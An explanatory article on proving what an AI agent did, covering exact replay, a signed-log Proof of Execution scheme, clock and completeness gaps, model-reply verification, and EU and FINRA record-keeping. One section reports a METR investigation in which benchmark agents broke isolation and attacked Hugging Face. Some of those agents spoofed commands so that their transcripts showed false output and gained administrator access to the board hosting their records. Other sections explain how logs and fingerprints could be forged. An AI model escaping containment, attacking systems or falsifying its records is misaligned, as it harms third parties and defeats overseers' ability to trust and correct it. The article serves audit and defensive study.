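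If the engineer instead changes the prompt so that the agent looks up the order before proposing a refund, the model has to reply live. To show that the change helps in this customer's case, the engineer has to run many live continuations from the same prefix with the change and just as many without it. Showing that a particular model decision caused the failure requires the same kind of comparison. Five continuations in each group will reveal only large effects. If the change makes no difference and three of the ten succeed, all three will be in the same group one time in six.

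Showing that the new prompt will reduce wrong refunds across the shop requires repeated runs from the start on a realistic mix of customers, rather than from a recorded prefix, because a prefix from one failed session represents only the customers who reach that point.

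## What does an exact replay prove to an auditor?

Suppose the customer in the refund example complains, and an auditor receives the event log and the harness's code. The auditor replays the run, and the gateway denies the payment at event 6, just as in the log. The code and the log are therefore consistent, but the replay can't show whether the log matches what happened in the shop, because every outside value in the replay comes from the log.

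Replay catches edits that conflict with what the code recomputes. If someone changed only the decision at event 6 to "allow", the gateway's code would compute "deny" again and the replay would diverge. But replay doesn't recompute clock readings or stored model replies, so an edit to one of those goes unnoticed as long as the rest of the log is consistent with it. An auditor may want to establish four things about the record, and exact replay alone fully establishes none of them.

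| What the auditor wants to establish | A false record that would still replay correctly |
|---|---|
| The log is unaltered | The shop wrongly denied the refund at 14:29:58 and later changed the clock reading to 14:30:05 |
| The log is complete | The agent also paid a stranger through a connection that nobody recorded |
| Each action was authorised | The gateway allowed a refund because of an approval that no supervisor gave |
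| The reply came from the stated model | An employee or a cheaper model wrote the proposal |

### Tying each action to a permission

*Proof of Execution* describes a scheme, PoE, that deals with alteration, completeness and authorisation together. PoE represents a run as three objects, x = (C, T, R).

C is the contract, which specifies whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which version of the policy applies and how long the permission lasts. The contract's name is a hash of its contents, so any change to the terms changes the name. T is the event stream. Every event carries the contract's hash, and an event with an outside effect also points to the gateway decision that allowed it. R is the replay context, which contains the planner version, tool definitions, random seeds and captured inputs such as tool replies.

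The scheme also divides the work so that no component can both act and write the evidence. The planner, which includes the model, can only propose actions. The gateway signs each of its decisions. Only the effector holds credentials that can change anything outside the system, and the recorder signs each event and adds it to the stream. This separation matters for agents because a malicious web page can manipulate a model without visibly changing it.

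A validator accepts the record if it is well formed and meets five conditions:

- a signed decision allowed the run under a contract that was in force and that nobody had revoked;
- every action with an outside effect follows a signed gateway decision that covers it;
- no outside effect follows from a denial;
- every event carries the hash of the previous event and a valid signature from the recorder;
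- the versions, seeds and captured inputs in R match the hashes in the events.

The system then issues a signed certificate. In the refund run, the agent tells the customer about the denial at event 7. The shop would have to be careful how it classed that message, because the validator would reject the whole record if an outside effect followed from a denial. The contract also has to be sensible. As the paper acknowledges, a contract that authorises harmful actions produces valid records of harmful runs.

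### Who holds the signing key?

Event 6 contains the hash of event 5, so changing the clock reading at event 5 from 14:30:05 to 14:29:55 produces a hash that no longer matches the one stored in event 6. To hide the change, a forger would have to rewrite event 6, then event 7, and sign all three events again with the recorder's key.

An outsider doesn't have that key, but the shop may. PoE assumes the key is safe, and one of the paper's counterexamples is a recorder that replaces old events and reseals them. An auditor who distrusts the shop therefore needs a recent hash that the shop can't change. If the shop had sent the auditor the hash of event 7 on the evening of the refund, any later edit to the run would give a different hash. The auditor's copy would also reveal if the last events had been cut from the log. The links alone can't reveal this, because a chain that stops at event 5 is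 still valid.

### Which clock counts?

PoE checks a contract's validity against recorder time, which the recorder assigns when it seals an event. Wall-clock times from other machines are only advisory. Otherwise, someone who set back the clock on the agent's machine could make an expired permission look current.

The paper assumes that recorder time never moves backwards within a run, but this doesn't make the recorder's clock accurate. A recorder that ran ten seconds slow would stamp a payment made at 14:30:05 as 14:29:55. Its times would still increase from event to event, so the assumption would hold and the validator could accept a late payment. When a five-second difference can change the outcome, an auditor also needs evidence of how well the recorder's clock was synchronised. The payment service's timestamp would be a useful check.

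### Things that never reached the log

PoE derives completeness from how it handles credentials. If only the effector can make a payment, and it must first receive the recorder's signed acknowledgement, every payment has an event. A crash after the acknowledgement but before the payment leaves an event for a payment that never happened, which an auditor can resolve by checking with the payment service. A leaked credential is worse, because whoever has it can pay without going through the effector.

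An auditor can check for missing actions by comparing the log with a record that someone else kept. If the payment service lists 51 refunds from the agent and the log contains 50, the log is missing one.

A missing input is harder to find. PoE's replay theorem, proved by the same kind of induction as exact replay, covers the final result and the changes to stored data, but it holds only if each step has declared everything it reads.

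Two shops can have identical logs even though their gateways handle refunds differently. Suppose one gateway applies only the expiry rule, while the other also reads a server setting that can switch refunds off and that nobody has declared as an input. Both logs contain the reading 14:30:05 and the decision "deny", so a checker that reads only the log can't tell the shops apart. Replay may not distinguish them either, since the expiry rule is enough to produce the denial. The auditor has to look beyond the log, for instance by reading the gateway's code or running it where every undeclared read fails.

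The paper includes this limit in its security result. Roughly, the chance that an attacker gets a false record past the validator is at most

P(forged signature or hash collision) + ε(unrecorded effect) + ε(undeclared input) + ε(clock moving backwards).

Good cryptography makes the first term negligible. The other three depend on how well the organization runs its systems, and the paper gives no values for them. If one run in a thousand has an undeclared input, the bound can't fall below one in a thousand, however strong the signatures are. I expect most of the useful auditing work to be checking credentials and code.

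### What the prototype's tests covered

The developers measured PoE on a single machine, with 1,000 trials per workload. The time for one action with an outside effect rose 65.9%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds. The time for a batch of 50 parallel flows rose 4.4%, from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds. PoE added about 2.7 milliseconds in both cases, so the percentages differ mainly because the batch took longer to begin with.

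The attack tests covered only some of the threats listed in the paper. The developers injected actions that skipped the gateway and records with replaced, reordered or deleted events, running 10,000 trials of each. The validator rejected all of them and accepted every unmodified record. As the paper says, this follows from how the checks work, so the tests mainly confirm that the code implements those checks. The tests didn't cover unauthorised runs, effects after a denial, evasion of replay or stolen credentials. An attacker with stolen credentials could act without creating any event for the validator to reject.

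### Deriving the denial again

To check the denial at event 6, an auditor needs only four items.

| Item | Value in the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version in force | Allow only if the latest clock reading is before the expiry | A later version with a one-minute grace period would allow the payment |
| Approval | $40, expires at 14:30:00, with the supervisor's identity | It sets the deadline and shows who gave permission |
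| Proposal at event 2 | Refund $40 | The amount has to match the approval |
| Clock reading at event 5 | 14:30:05 | With the earlier reading, 14:29:50, the gateway would allow the payment |

The auditor can then work out the decision by hand, without the model, the order details or the rest of the harness. A full replay is useful for questions about how the harness reached that point, such as why it looked up the order before checking the time again.

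The policy version may be the hardest item to recover, because companies edit their rules and prompts all the time. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes giving every prompt, tool, model and policy its own version and grouping them into baselines that nobody can change afterwards. The five platforms it compares for operating AI applications all keep versions of prompts, but none offers such a baseline for the whole configuration.

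### Did the stated model write the reply?

PoE can record a model's name and protect the recorded reply from later edits, but it can't show that the named model produced the reply. Recomputing the reply bit for bit requires batch-invariant software and matching hardware. Cryptographic proofs of the computation exist, but they are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such system would need about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token reply and another 18 days to check it.

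Their own method tolerates small numerical differences. While the model generates a reply, the provider saves a fingerprint of the values in the model's last layer. Every 32 tokens, it keeps the 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into 258 bytes. A verifier later runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass and compares the values. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. The reply passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits are close for the values whose exponents match.

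Across different GPUs and attention routines, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. The tests produced no false positives or false negatives. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in honest runs, which partly explains the lack of false positives, but the gap between 28 and 67 is reassuring. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a training project used this method to check replies from untrusted computers, up to 100 times faster than those computers could generate them.

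The fingerprint has a serious weakness as evidence about a single reply. A provider could write any text it liked, run it through the model and obtain a perfect fingerprint, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR*. A shop that ran its own model could change $40 to $400 in the proposal and compute a new fingerprint. Ong and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes to the prompt or the model's weights are much harder to detect, and that the margin for 8-bit arithmetic is small.

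Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens instead, using the seed. In the earlier sampling example, the totals after adding the seed's noise were 1.81 for "refund" and 2.17 for "store credit". If the log contains "refund", the verifier finds that the recorded token falls short of the winner by

δ = 2.17 − 1.81 = 0.36.

Rounding can explain a tiny shortfall but probably not one this large. The method, Token-DiFR, averages the shortfalls over many tokens after capping extreme values, then compares the result with averages from honest runs. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's exactly.

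With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance at a false-positive rate of 1%, or about 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest batches. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one mixture-of-experts model on mixed hardware, the standard score did not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

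A refund proposal may contain only 50 tokens. Pooling it with thousands of others can show that a provider generally runs the right model, but averaging could mask a single altered word. The verifier also needs the model's weights, the seed and the sampling code, so customers of closed models can't use the method. A provider could sign its replies, which would show who sent them but not which model produced them.

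### OpenAI's agents and their transcripts

Investigators ran into several of these problems in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a program through one specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI.

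They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked, were reset.

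The transcripts had no exact times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were accurate enough to chart the attack by the hour, but settling a dispute over a five-second deadline would require more precise records.

Some of the transcripts were also false in places, because the agents had learned to replace one command with another while the transcript showed the original. In one test, the transcript showed a command that prints "REAL" and then waits, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such substitutions. An exact replay would return "SPOOFTEST" every time, and hash links would protect the false output from later edits. Running the recorded command again would expose this kind of substitution.

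The substitutions the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the steps to set them up were visible in the transcripts. METR could not rule out subtler substitutions, or that agents had successfully edited logs afterwards. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

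They also couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They couldn't test whether that model would have behaved differently with solvable tasks, since that required new live runs. The agreed scope also excluded how far the agents might have gone in other circumstances.

Even the records the three investigators had were too long for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that these terms meant the report couldn't be called independent. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where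 the report notes a removal.

### Records or replay?

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, says the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article doesn't require that the run can be executed again, so a readable trace could satisfy it even if several boundary values were missing.

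These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates. Logging becomes mandatory on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A shop's refund agent would probably fall into neither group.

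FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. According to *Proof of Execution*, a new section on generative AI discusses supervision, record-keeping, testing and monitoring for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The paper argues that deterministic replay would help firms meet these expectations, but nothing in its account indicates that FINRA requires replay.

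### Reasoning, personal data and deletion

Many hosted models return only a summary of their reasoning, or none at all. This doesn't prevent an exact replay, because the harness never received the hidden text. But it leaves the auditor with less evidence about why the model proposed a refund. The researchers at OpenAI could read the raw reasoning, which helped them conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty snippets verbatim.

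A log complete enough for exact replay also contains a lot of personal data, including the customer's messages and whatever the order lookup returned. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, lists the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

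Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. In PoE's prototype, the event stream for a standard eight-event run compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, so six months of 10,000 runs a day would take up about 2 gigabytes. Captured tool replies and documents could make that ten to a hundred times larger.

Deleting personal data is more awkward, because removing part of an event's contents changes its hash. PoE partly avoids this by putting only hashes of the inputs in the event stream and keeping the inputs in R. If the shop deletes a customer's order details from R, the links between events stay valid. But the validator can no longer match the captured inputs to their hashes, and a replay has nothing to return for the order lookup. The shop could validate the run before the deletion and keep the certificate, but a later auditor would have to trust that earlier check.

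A hash can also reveal the data it replaced. Someone who suspects that a deleted field held a particular phone number can hash that number and check whether it matches the stored hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the field before hashing, provided it deletes the random value along with the data.

For the disputed refund, the shop may not need to keep the customer's details for long. The policy version, the approval, the proposed amount and the second clock reading are enough to derive the denial again, and none of them has to include the customer's name or address.
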